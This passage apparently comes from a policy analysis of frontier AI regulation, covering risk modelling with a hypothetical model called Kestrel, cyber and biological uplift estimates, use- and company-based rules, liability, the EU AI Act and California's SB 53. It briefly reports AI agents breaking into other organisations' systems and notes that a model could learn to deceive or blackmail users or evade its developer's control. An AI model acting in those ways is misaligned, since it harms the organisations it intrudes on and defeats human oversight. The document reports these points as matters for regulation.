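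Casper and colleagues' main historical precedent is tobacco. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped run its campaign of denial, later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay". They compare the doctor's testimony with a 1990 paper against action on climate change and the 2024 letter about SB 1047, and the three passages sound alike.

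The comparison with tobacco, acid rain and climate change proves less than its proponents suggest. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so the tobacco industry was disputing strong evidence. The evidence about AI and mass casualties was much thinner in 2024. In all three cases, the warnings also turned out to be right. A fair test would include warnings that proved false, where asking for more evidence saved money.

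More usefully, they distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with a system, from process rules, which govern how developers go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. Weak science can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to require the label sooner.

The payoff table can show why. Suppose the chance that the danger is real is 0.5%. Waiting then has an expected loss of $5 billion and regulating $10.5 billion, so expected value favours waiting. Now suppose a reporting rule costs $0.1 billion and would reveal a real danger in time for lawmakers to regulate. In that case it would reduce the loss from 1,000 to 110, an expected saving of

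0.005 × 890 = $4.45 billion

The reporting rule would be worth its cost even if it had only a 2.3% chance of revealing the danger in time. This estimate leaves out false alarms, which could lead lawmakers to spend $10 billion for nothing, but the rule could produce many of them and still be worth its cost.

Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures, including registration of the largest models, risk assessments by the developer and by outsiders, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. As of February 2025, they counted nine fully in place in the EU and one in the United States. Most of the measures require companies to write things down. Without a legal duty to do so, an engineer may be told to keep quiet, since lawyers often advise against written records. A memo about a known danger can lose a company a lawsuit, as Ford found over one of its cars.

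The two sides in this debate disagree less than the rhetoric implies. Casper and colleagues criticise a 2024 article by Bommasani and 16 others, five of whom they say had undisclosed industry affiliations. That is a reason to read the article carefully, but Bommasani and colleagues asked for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policies, and they too called for a registry and incident reporting. Even Ferrari could support most of the 15 measures, since they would help outsiders inspect models and don't depend on believing in any particular catastrophe.

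### Turning a scenario into a duty

Reporting rules don't specify when a developer should hold a model back. A regulator needs a limit for that, and a test score alone isn't enough to set one. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's capabilities as sources of risk rather than as risks, because the harm also depends on who uses the model and how well the target can defend itself. Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem. In 1975 the American Reactor Safety Study divided a reactor meltdown into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each, and combined the estimates.

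Suppose a regulator worries that criminals will use Northmoor's model, Kestrel, to attack hospitals. (The numbers here are invented.) The regulator first has to name the harm precisely, for example an attack that disables a hospital group's network for over a week, at an average cost of $50 million. It then maps the steps the attackers must take, which are to break in, spread through the network, and encrypt the files and backups.

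Next come the estimates. Criminals make 100 attempts a year. Without AI they have a 20% chance of breaking in, then a 25% chance of spreading, then a 20% chance of encrypting everything:

0.20 × 0.25 × 0.20 = 1%

With Kestrel's help, these rise to 30%, 40% and 25%:

0.30 × 0.40 × 0.25 = 3%

Attacks succeed three times as often, even though no single step has become even twice as easy. Kestrel therefore raises the expected loss by $100 million a year, from $50 million (100 × 1% × $50 million) to $150 million.

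The legislature has to decide how much added loss is tolerable, because this can't be calculated. Suppose it sets the limit at $40 million a year. Northmoor then chooses safeguards, such as a filter and account checks that prevent 70% of attackers from getting useful help. The added loss falls to $30 million.

Finally, Northmoor has to argue in a safety case that this remaining risk is acceptable. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), following the British Ministry of Defence, defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. An inspector can check much of the safety case by rerunning the hacking tests, hiring a red team to attack the filter, and asking where the figure of 100 attempts came from.

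The least certain number is the uplift, which is how much better the attackers do with Kestrel than without it:

| Uplift in success rate | Success rate | Added loss, no safeguards | Added loss, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | $0 | $0 |
| Threefold | 3% | $100 million | $30 million |
| Tenfold | 10% | $450 million | $135 million |

If experts can't rule out either end of this range, the added loss could be anywhere from zero to $450 million a year. At the low end Northmoor needs no safeguards, and at the high end it would have to stop 91% of attackers to meet the limit.

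But the regulator only needs to know whether the uplift is above or below about 3.7, because with the proposed safeguards, Kestrel stays within the limit as long as the uplift is below that figure. The law should also state whether the developer must meet the limit on its best estimate or on a pessimistic one. Otherwise the rule will allow both Northmoor's estimate of threefold and its critics' estimate of tenfold.

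Companies have mostly avoided such numbers. Jackson and colleagues note that the companies' safety frameworks rely on phrases like "meaningful uplift", which two assessors can interpret differently. For biological weapons, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that assessors tend to run uplift trials with human participants, presumably because nobody has reliable estimates of how likely an attack is. A regulator could likewise limit the uplift rather than the final loss. That rule would be easier to enforce, but it would turn the duty back into a test of what the model can do, and the scenario would only be the reason for the test.

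### Estimates for cybercrime

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from a project led by the non-profit SaferAI, is the most detailed published attempt to quantify risk scenarios. It models nine kinds of attack, from amateur email fraud to state espionage. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success.

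One scenario involves gangs of about ten people who exploit a flaw in a small company's public-facing software, steal its data and encrypt its systems. Without AI, the estimate is

10 gangs × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The report shows how the researchers calculated each number. They started with roughly 700 groups and individuals who attack with rented ransomware, and assumed that about 200 were gangs of the right size. They estimated that 40% of these gangs attack companies of this size, 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and 29% of those get in through a software flaw. That leaves about ten gangs, with a plausible range of one to 40. The figure of 200 attempts is a compromise between separate calculations that gave 150, 350 and 400. This is guesswork in places, but a critic who thinks there are 30 gangs can change that number and recalculate the result.

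Murray and colleagues estimated the effect of AI using two hacking benchmarks with 40 tasks each. They asked nine cybersecurity experts how each factor would change if criminals had an AI that could solve a given task. The experts answered separately, discussed their reasons, and then answered again. One scenario required 50 estimates from each expert, so for the other eight scenarios the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts. On the scenario that both the humans and Claude assessed, the humans' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times as large as Claude's.

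The models showed higher risk in seven of the nine scenarios with the best AI of October 2025. For the ransomware gangs, the simulated experts gave these figures for the total annual loss:

| AI available to the criminals | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| Able to solve every benchmark task | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

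AI has improved a lot since, so the lower row is probably closer to the present. The most likely loss roughly doubles between the rows, but the high estimate is about 200 times the low one in the first row and almost 100 times in the second. Such a model can suggest whether the risk is rising or falling, but it couldn't show whether a developer had met a limit of, say, $150 million. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

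Some of the links are also weak. The researchers used a benchmark of cryptography puzzles to predict the size of ransom payments, and they admit that neither of their benchmarks suits that purpose well. They assumed that criminals can get round any safeguards and left out defenders' use of AI. AI appeared to reduce risk in two scenarios, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline. The narrower ranges excluded the rare, very expensive attacks that raise the average.

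Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts and found no agreement on the best way to build these models. One alternative uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities that analysts update as evidence arrives, to estimate the chance that a threat crosses a limit regulators have set. A larger model needs more evidence about how its parts depend on each other, since five factors have ten pairs that might be correlated and 20 factors have 190. The baseline is also disappearing, because once most criminals use AI routinely, nobody will have current records of how they would do without it.

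### Estimates for biological attacks

The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people and infected 17 others. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), investigators concluded that the attacker had sophisticated laboratory equipment and knew how to produce highly purified spores. Few people have such skills, and few of them want to kill strangers. *Dark Speculation* (2025) describes the basic worry that AI could give these skills to people who already want to kill.

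*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates this risk using historical cases, expert judgement and the rates of comparable events. In its main scenario, AI increases the number of science and engineering graduates able to synthesise dangerous pathogens, and the annual chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. This adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion in damage. Dividing the added deaths by the added probability gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, so the result depends heavily on how severe such an epidemic would be.

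*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 general forecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people. The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Later tests found that models had already matched such a team.

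If each epidemic killed 100,000 people, the minimum for one to count, an extra 1.2 percentage points of risk would mean 1,200 more expected deaths a year, a tenth of Righetti's figure. With Righetti's implied average of 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, the same increase would mean about 17,000, so the two results are closer than they look. They cover different attackers, though, and both depend largely on expert judgement, so their agreement is better evidence of what experts believe than of how often attacks would happen.

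### Anyone can write a scenario

A determined critic can imagine a catastrophe for any technology, and a vivid scenario may persuade people more than it should. Each added detail makes a scenario easier to picture but less likely to happen. If a scenario requires five steps, each with a 50% chance given the ones before it, the whole scenario has only about a 3% chance of happening. Developers could not comply with a law that required them to address every scenario anyone proposed.

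Murray and colleagues narrowed their list by combining types of attacker, target and method, then removing combinations that were unrealistic, nearly identical to another, or unlikely to benefit from AI. They also favoured attacks that had been common in the past. This kept the project manageable, but a preference for past attacks tends to exclude the unprecedented disasters that motivate the precautionary argument. They acknowledge that new kinds of attack would need a different approach. Jackson and colleagues describe one in which assessors work through a standard list of a system's abilities, knowledge, tools and areas of impact. This at least makes assessors less likely to miss a danger because nobody has written a convincing scenario for it.

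Dismissing scenarios one at a time is also a problem, because small risks add up. If fifty independent scenarios each have a 0.1% chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is about 4.9%. A legislature could deal with both problems by requiring developers to analyse only scenarios that name an attacker or a malfunction, a victim, and at least one step that a test could show the model cannot perform. Most accounts of AI-assisted hacking would qualify. Some accounts of human extinction would not qualify unless their supporters made them more specific.

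### Precaution has a worst case too

The payoff table assumed that regulation could never cost more than $10 billion plus whatever damage it failed to prevent. Suppose a strict licensing law delayed an AI-designed vaccine, and a natural pandemic arrived during the delay and caused an extra $2,000 billion of damage. The worst case under regulation would then be worse than the worst case under waiting, so maximin would favour waiting. Anyone can reverse maximin's advice by adding a bad enough outcome to the row for the option it favours. Repealing the law later wouldn't bring back the people who died, so this loss would be as irreversible as the one the law was meant to prevent.

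Tokson sensibly concedes that regulation may be unjustified if the benefits it blocks outweigh the harms it prevents. But this requires comparing uncertain benefits with uncertain harms, which maximin was supposed to avoid. A lawmaker who has to make that comparison anyway might as well write down rough probabilities and let others dispute them.

Casper and colleagues have an easier answer because they mainly defend process rules. They call the harm of some companies having to do unnecessary paperwork practically negligible. That may be true for OpenAI, but the paperwork would be a noticeable burden for a start-up with 12 employees, so the registration trigger should be high enough to exempt it. Their answer also applies only to mild rules. A law that can stop a developer from releasing a model might delay medicines and other benefits, so it has to prevent enough harm to justify that delay.

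### When people adapt to the rule

A pathway model treats harm as a chain of steps, each with a probability. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that this misdescribes societies, because companies, criminals and officials react to each other and to the rules. Regulation can then move a harm somewhere less visible without reducing it. He thinks better estimates won't solve this, because risk-based rules treat risk as an attribute of a system, when it arises from how people use and respond to the system.

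His example is a law that requires bias audits for high-risk hiring software. Companies respond by splitting one program into several smaller ones, each of which escapes the strict rules. Suppose a regulator accepts any tool that passes women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. Three tools used in succession each pass women at 90% of the men's rate, so each is acceptable. But

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73%

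and the hiring process as a whole fails the standard. Every audit is clean, while small competitors that can't afford the compliance work leave the market.

Paz says this pattern occurs repeatedly, but he gives an illustration rather than a documented case. The same trick would defeat many property-based rules, since a developer can split a training project to stay below a compute threshold. The direct remedy is to measure the result that matters, in this case who gets hired, rather than each component.

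His criticism is harder to answer when the people who adapt are attackers. Murray and colleagues note that some ransomware gangs have stopped encrypting files and now only steal them, which makes part of the modelled pathway obsolete. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a standard Bayesian network can't represent feedback, such as hospitals improving their defences after a wave of attacks and criminals then changing targets. Paz wants regulators to simulate such reactions before adopting a rule, monitor what happens across the whole system, and revise the rule as they learn. He doesn't reject risk assessment altogether. A regulator could apply much of his approach to safety cases by giving them an expiry date.

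Northmoor's safety case shows why a rule based on model properties would need a risk scenario. Its safeguards met the $40 million limit on the assumption that criminals make 100 attempts a year. If Kestrel proved so useful that they made 300, and the same share got through the safeguards, the added loss would be $190 million, even though the model had not changed.

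## The case for regulating uses or companies instead

Retesting Kestrel would not have revealed the extra attacks on hospitals. Some scholars would therefore regulate a model's uses or its developer, or rely more on the courts.

### One model in a hospital and in a game

Suppose a game studio also buys access to Kestrel and has it write a shopkeeper's lines in a fantasy game. The studio wants Kestrel to make things up, but in the hospital an invented detail about a patient's allergy could kill someone. A limit on false statements strict enough for the hospital would prevent Kestrel from writing the shopkeeper's lines properly, so no single limit would suit both uses.

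Wang and colleagues think general-purpose models are poor targets for regulation because their uses raise no common concern. Programs that score loans, screen tenants or sort job applicants raise similar worries about whether decisions are fair and can be explained, so one law can cover them all. The uses of a general-purpose model share only the model's technical properties, such as its size and training compute, so lawmakers who want a single rule for the model end up basing it on those properties. Wang and colleagues call the resulting rules "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

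They make a similar complaint about testing. Testers can check a loan-scoring program against what borrowers did, but Kestrel's performance in the hospital also depends on the hospital's instructions, fine-tuning and staff. They criticise SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, for this reason, because it would have made developers assess a model's capacity for critical harm before release. Their criticism is stronger for patient rankings than for hacking, where a tester can at least see whether the model broke in.

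Under a use-based approach, the hospital would answer to medical regulators and the studio to consumer and child protection regulators. The medical regulator would still have to measure how often Kestrel ranks an urgent patient too low, and how often the clinician who confirms the ranking notices the error. Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, doubt that human oversight catches many errors. People react slowly, find the work dull, and rarely see the worst errors because they are uncommon. If Kestrel makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 rankings, an inspector who reviews 1,000 at random has less than a 10% chance of finding even one.

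### When a use rule comes too late

Rules on how AI is used work best when officials can find the users. They can find a hospital and revoke its licence, but they may be unable to do either to someone who has downloaded a model's weights. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, points out that no single law governs how computers are built, yet people who commit crimes with them are liable. He was writing for Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm with a stake in light regulation of developers. The comparison with computers is reasonable for fraud, but the threat of prison may not deter someone who wants to start an epidemic, and a conviction afterwards would not stop the disease from spreading.

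Britain has mostly regulated AI at the point of use, through the existing regulator for each sector. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, thinks this works for some problems but also wants compulsory tests before release. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) likewise recommends special rules for the most powerful systems alongside the rules on uses.

Some harms could also begin in the developer's laboratory. In a Carnegie Endowment paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) note that during training a model might acquire a tendency to deceive people. Its users would have little chance of detecting this and might be the people it deceives, so it makes no sense to impose a duty on users as protection against a model that blackmails them.

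Ball and Ramakrishnan also dispute that use rules are a light burden. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required impact assessments wherever AI materially affected people's access to jobs, loans and other services. They read it as covering even the small choices that lead up to a decision. An employer might have needed an assessment to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm picks who sees the advertisement. Their example is a small business, which they acknowledge the bill exempted, but a larger employer would have faced the same question. A narrower rule, such as one on ranking emergency patients, would avoid most of this problem.

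Wang and colleagues offer a partial answer to the problem of open weights, which is to look at the whole "risk chain", every step from a harmful intention to the harm. Someone who wants to release a pathogen has to turn an idea into a genetic sequence, turn the sequence into a living organism, and then grow, test and spread it. Governments can require suppliers to screen orders for biological materials and laboratories to control access, whichever model the attacker used. Regulators would then check whether AI lets attackers skip steps or use materials that nobody controls. This seems promising for biology, but a hacker needs little beyond a computer, so regulators have fewer places to intervene.

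### Technical proxies as a last resort

A proxy is something lawmakers measure in place of what they want to regulate. Wang and colleagues object that one such proxy, a compute threshold, can miss a low-compute program that spreads misinformation and catch a harmless climate model. How often proxies fail is an empirical question. Wang and colleagues also make the legal objection that companies can learn from a precise technical rule exactly what to avoid to escape regulation.

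European law on genetically modified crops targeted recombinant DNA technology. Seed producers turned instead to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations, and the resulting crops may be as risky as genetically modified ones, or riskier. The legal scholar Dan Burk calls this "perverse innovation". Breeders had used radiation for decades before the law, so the law could have encouraged the practice but not started it. A compute threshold for AI models could similarly encourage distillation.

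In a footnote, Wang and colleagues concede that covering too much or too little is a fault of bright-line rules in general. A rule on how hospitals with more than 200 beds use AI would have the same fault. A law requiring image generators to have "effective" filters would be a technical rule without a bright line, but companies and courts would then argue about what "effective" means.

They would allow technical rules under three conditions:

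1. Rules about uses and consequences are demonstrably impractical.
2. The harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology.
3. The benefits of the rule outweigh its costs.

Supporters of regulating uses or companies think some technical rules might be justified, such as requiring image generators to block sexual images of real people, because that harm is well documented and happens immediately, cheaply and at scale. They also accept that catastrophic misuse of general-purpose models may call for technical rules, even though nobody can assign it a precise probability. This brings them close to the precautionary camp on the most serious risks, but they still ask for evidence that a harm is plausible. They could therefore accept a compute threshold meant to reduce the risk of biological weapons and reject the same threshold as a general way of regulating AI.

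### Rules for the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate the few large companies that develop the most powerful systems. Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The duties could range from disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face, and Ball and Ramakrishnan don't choose between them.

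Some proponents of regulating AI companies compare them to banks. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a pill that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous through something its maker does later. They supervise banks as companies because a bank's failure can make a safe product risky overnight. An AI company can also create dangers that no test of a model would find. It might let a foreign government steal a secret training method, fail to vet an employee who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the committee meant to prevent both. It might also run dozens of small models together, each below any compute threshold, or use an unreleased model to trade on financial markets.

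A company rule also avoids having to decide when a modified model counts as new. Northmoor could report every few months on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in any version of Kestrel. If the law applied only to models with a dangerous capability, Northmoor would have a reason not to look for one. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending trigger removes that incentive, although a duty to report discoveries could restore some of it.

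The trigger still requires measurement. Northmoor spends $2 billion a year on AI, but if $1.2 billion of that pays for chips used to answer customers' questions, its research spending is only $0.8 billion and the law doesn't apply. An inspector who doubts this split needs records of how the chips were used, which are the same records a compute threshold requires. The sample statute also defines the research it covers by the kind of model the company is trying to build, so it still depends on model properties. Northmoor might divide its spending between subsidiaries, but courts and bank regulators can already treat companies under common control as one.

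The more serious problem is that a small developer could have a dangerous model. The distilled 70-billion-parameter model described earlier took 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. On chips that perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, that is about 830,000 chip-hours, or $1.7 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. Even if salaries and failed experiments raised the total to $50 million, the developer would have spent only a twentieth of the amount that triggers the law. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect more such cases. In its model, extra computation brings diminishing returns, so the advantage of very large models shrinks and developers with little money catch up.

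Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this. They suggest a separate company regime if there are few dangerous developers, and heavy investment in defences if there are many. They still think the largest companies would need special rules, because new kinds of danger are likely to appear there first. That is a good argument for a company rule, but not for relying on it alone. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) mentions another possible trigger, the number of commercial users. This would cover a small company that many businesses depend on, but would miss a dangerous model with only a few users.

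In the hospital example, rules for companies have the opposite weakness. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) observes that the developer knows the model best but may be badly placed to judge whether an action is acceptable in a customer's business. Northmoor's head of security can protect the weights without knowing anything about how the hospital treats chest pain. Some statutes already assign the strictest duties based on company size, as the Center for Data Innovation notes of California's, but they combine it with a compute threshold.

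### Leashes and safety management systems

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, compare a general-purpose model to a Swiss army knife. A restaurant might use a model to take orders, which is fairly harmless, and then to answer customers' questions about allergens, which is riskier. No regulator could write a performance standard for every use in advance. Coglianese and Crum therefore prefer management-based regulation, which requires a company to find and control its own risks under outside supervision.

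In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum describe the required routine as "plan-do-check-act". Northmoor would list Kestrel's likely uses and failures, introduce safeguards, test them and collect complaints, fix what had gone wrong, and then start again. The law would require the routine and allow audits of it, but would mostly let Northmoor choose the safeguards. The leash in the title refers to this continuing oversight, in contrast to a fixed barrier.

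They cite research that found lower levels of toxic air pollution in American states that required factories to plan how to prevent it, and fewer foodborne illnesses after similar rules for food producers took effect. These results are encouraging, but factories can measure what they release and health agencies count illnesses, while an AI company may never learn that its model helped a criminal.

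Coglianese and Crum warn that companies may just go "through the motions", so an auditor needs information about how the company trained the model and how it behaves in use. Ferrari wanted outsiders to be able to inspect much of this information. The auditor could also check how long Northmoor took to fix each problem in a sample of those reported. To decide who should be regulated, Coglianese and Crum suggest asking whether a person doing the same job would need regulation. A triage nurse does but a writer of game dialogue doesn't, so their approach would still treat Kestrel's two uses differently.

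Stoica (2026), in *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, proposes an "AI Safety Management System" built around continuous, independent assessment of what AI does after release. Acts that are illegal for a person would remain illegal when done with AI, and regulation would go no further. Companies that monitor their systems in good faith, disclose incidents and fix them quickly would get some legal protection. Stoica co-founded Arena, a company that evaluates AI models, so he has a commercial interest in continuous evaluation.

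The comparison with people in his title is weaker than it sounds, because governments restrict some dangerous capabilities before anyone commits a crime, for example by licensing explosives. Aviation is a better guide. It has had an international standard for safety management systems since 2013, but according to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, fixed requirements remain central to the design and certification of aircraft. Continuous assessment also requires records of use, which nobody collects when people run downloaded weights on their own machines.

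### Leaving it to the courts

Liability doesn't require lawmakers to predict every harm. Whoever is responsible for a harm pays for it, and so has a reason to prevent it. Kretschmer and colleagues, who first wrote about the EU's AI Act while it was still a draft, would replace its complex duties for high-risk systems with a simpler duty to correct unlawful results quickly. They divide liability according to how often the system is updated and why its data went wrong:

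| Source of the problem | System deployed once | System updated continually |
|---|---|---|
| Outside events, such as a change in the world | Developer | Developer |
| Strategic behaviour, such as users gaming the system | Deployer | Developer and deployer jointly |

The hospital fine-tunes Kestrel on new records every month, so it belongs in the right-hand column. If a new disease appears and Kestrel ranks its victims too low, Northmoor is liable. If patients learn which words move them up the queue and a patient who doesn't use them dies waiting, Northmoor and the hospital share liability. For an open model, Kretschmer and colleagues would hold the deployer liable first. Their proposal would let developers escape liability only if they had disclosed enough about their inputs, particularly data, which also puts pressure on companies to be transparent.

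A court still needs evidence about the model. American product liability is nominally strict, meaning the injured person needn't prove carelessness. But *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that in cases about design or warnings, the claimant now has to show that a reasonable alternative design existed or that the warning was inadequate. Moonshot could show what data filtering did to Kimi K3.1 Pro because it had trained a second version without the filtering, but a patient's lawyer can't train another version of Kestrel to make a similar comparison. *Acting with AI* (2026) suggests treating inadequate or selectively kept logs as evidence of a design defect, which could shift the burden of proof to the company that controlled the logs.

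The court must then divide the blame between the developer and the customer. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes a new Colorado law that divides it by relative fault in certain discrimination cases. Wang and colleagues expect such disputes to be slow and expensive, because fine-tuning changes the model itself and a court can't easily separate the developer's contribution from the customer's.

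Liability also gives small companies too little reason to be careful. Suppose a developer with $5 million in assets wants to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in damage. The expected damage is $10 million, but the company can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is $50,000. Paying $1 million for a safeguard that removed the danger would lose the company money, even though it would prevent ten times that amount in expected damage. A government could require the company to carry insurance for the full $1 billion, but the insurer would have to estimate the probability of the damage to set a premium.

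## How current laws combine property triggers with risk duties

Legislators have mostly used both measurable properties and risk scenarios. A typical law on general-purpose models has a measurable trigger, such as training compute, and requires the developers it covers to assess how their models could cause a catastrophe. Where the legislature sets the trigger determines which developers have this duty. Northmoor's model, Kestrel, took 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train. That is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but below the 10²⁶ threshold in California, New York and Illinois, so Northmoor would have to assess Kestrel's risks under the EU law but not under the state laws.

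### The two tiers of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform many different tasks. Officials can't measure generality directly, so the European Commission's guidelines suggest counting a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video.

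Every provider (the Act's term for a company that puts such a model on the market) has duties that mostly concern the model's properties. It must keep technical documentation for the regulator on the architecture, number of parameters, training data, compute and energy use, which includes much of the same information as Ferrari's five layers. It must also explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish the summary of its training content. Open-source developers are exempt from the documentation and the explanation unless their model is in the upper tier.

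The upper tier is for models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that a model belongs there once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. On 16,384 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, Kestrel's training would take 106 days and pass the threshold on day 18. Northmoor has to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will pass it, so it should probably give notice around the start of training. It may argue that Kestrel poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, but the Act treats such cases as exceptional and the Commission can reject the argument.

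The Commission can also move a smaller model into the upper tier, using seven criteria in the Act's Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or substitutes for it such as cost and energy
- the kinds of input and output
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users there have access
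- the number of registered end users

These criteria might cover the distilled 70-billion-parameter model described earlier, which falls well below the compute threshold. None of them mentions a harm, and the closest is a reference to biological sequences as an example of a type of input or output.

The law addresses risk through the duties it places on providers in the upper tier. They must test their models (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect their models against theft and hacking.

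### The steps in the Code of Practice

The Act says little about how to assess a systemic risk. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code that summer, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Under that chapter, Northmoor would have to:

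1. Write a framework that explains how it will assess risks and who in the company is responsible for them.
2. Identify the risks. Every signatory must consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. Northmoor must also look for others.
3. Analyse each risk by testing Kestrel, mapping the paths from the model to the harm, estimating probability and severity, and collecting evidence after release.
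4. Decide whether the risk is acceptable, by comparing the results with tiers that Northmoor defined in advance and leaving a safety margin.
5. Add safeguards, secure the weights, and hold Kestrel back if the risk is still unacceptable.
6. Send the regulator a report on the model before release and keep it up to date.

The scenarios matter most in the second and third steps. In the fourth, the Code requires Northmoor to define the tiers by what a model can do, which Northmoor can measure. The report must also describe how Northmoor intends Kestrel to behave, which is a mild version of the model specifications that Lambert proposed. If something goes wrong, Northmoor has two to 15 days to report it, depending on the kind of harm.

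### Enforcement in the EU

These duties have applied since August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

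The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, who represents some of the providers. Providers with models in the upper tier received extra questions about their risk duties. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) puts the number of recipients at more than 30. The unit that evaluates models has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), or about one for each company.

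In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The threat followed incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems. By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of such incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

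The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the scope of the Act's reporting duty depends on how it defines a serious incident. The Act defines one by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The duty might not apply when a model breaks into a company's servers but does no obvious damage. The Institute thinks this legal uncertainty may be part of the reason OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared software.

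The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Most of the changes concern how AI is used. The rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2028. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that legislators rushed the law through so that the delay would begin before the original deadline of 2 August. The Omnibus also bans systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the AI Office alone now supervises an application when the same company made both the application and the model.

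The EU's rules on models have therefore become enforceable before many of its rules on uses. National authorities will handle much of the enforcement on uses, and they are behind schedule. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their point of contact, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai.

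### Three American states with nearly the same law

California's SB 53, the successor to the vetoed SB 1047, took effect in January 2026. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) explains that the law covers anyone who uses more than 10²⁶ operations to develop a model, but that most provisions apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had over $500 million in revenue the previous year.

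The law is more specific than the AI Act about what it is meant to prevent. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, the law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

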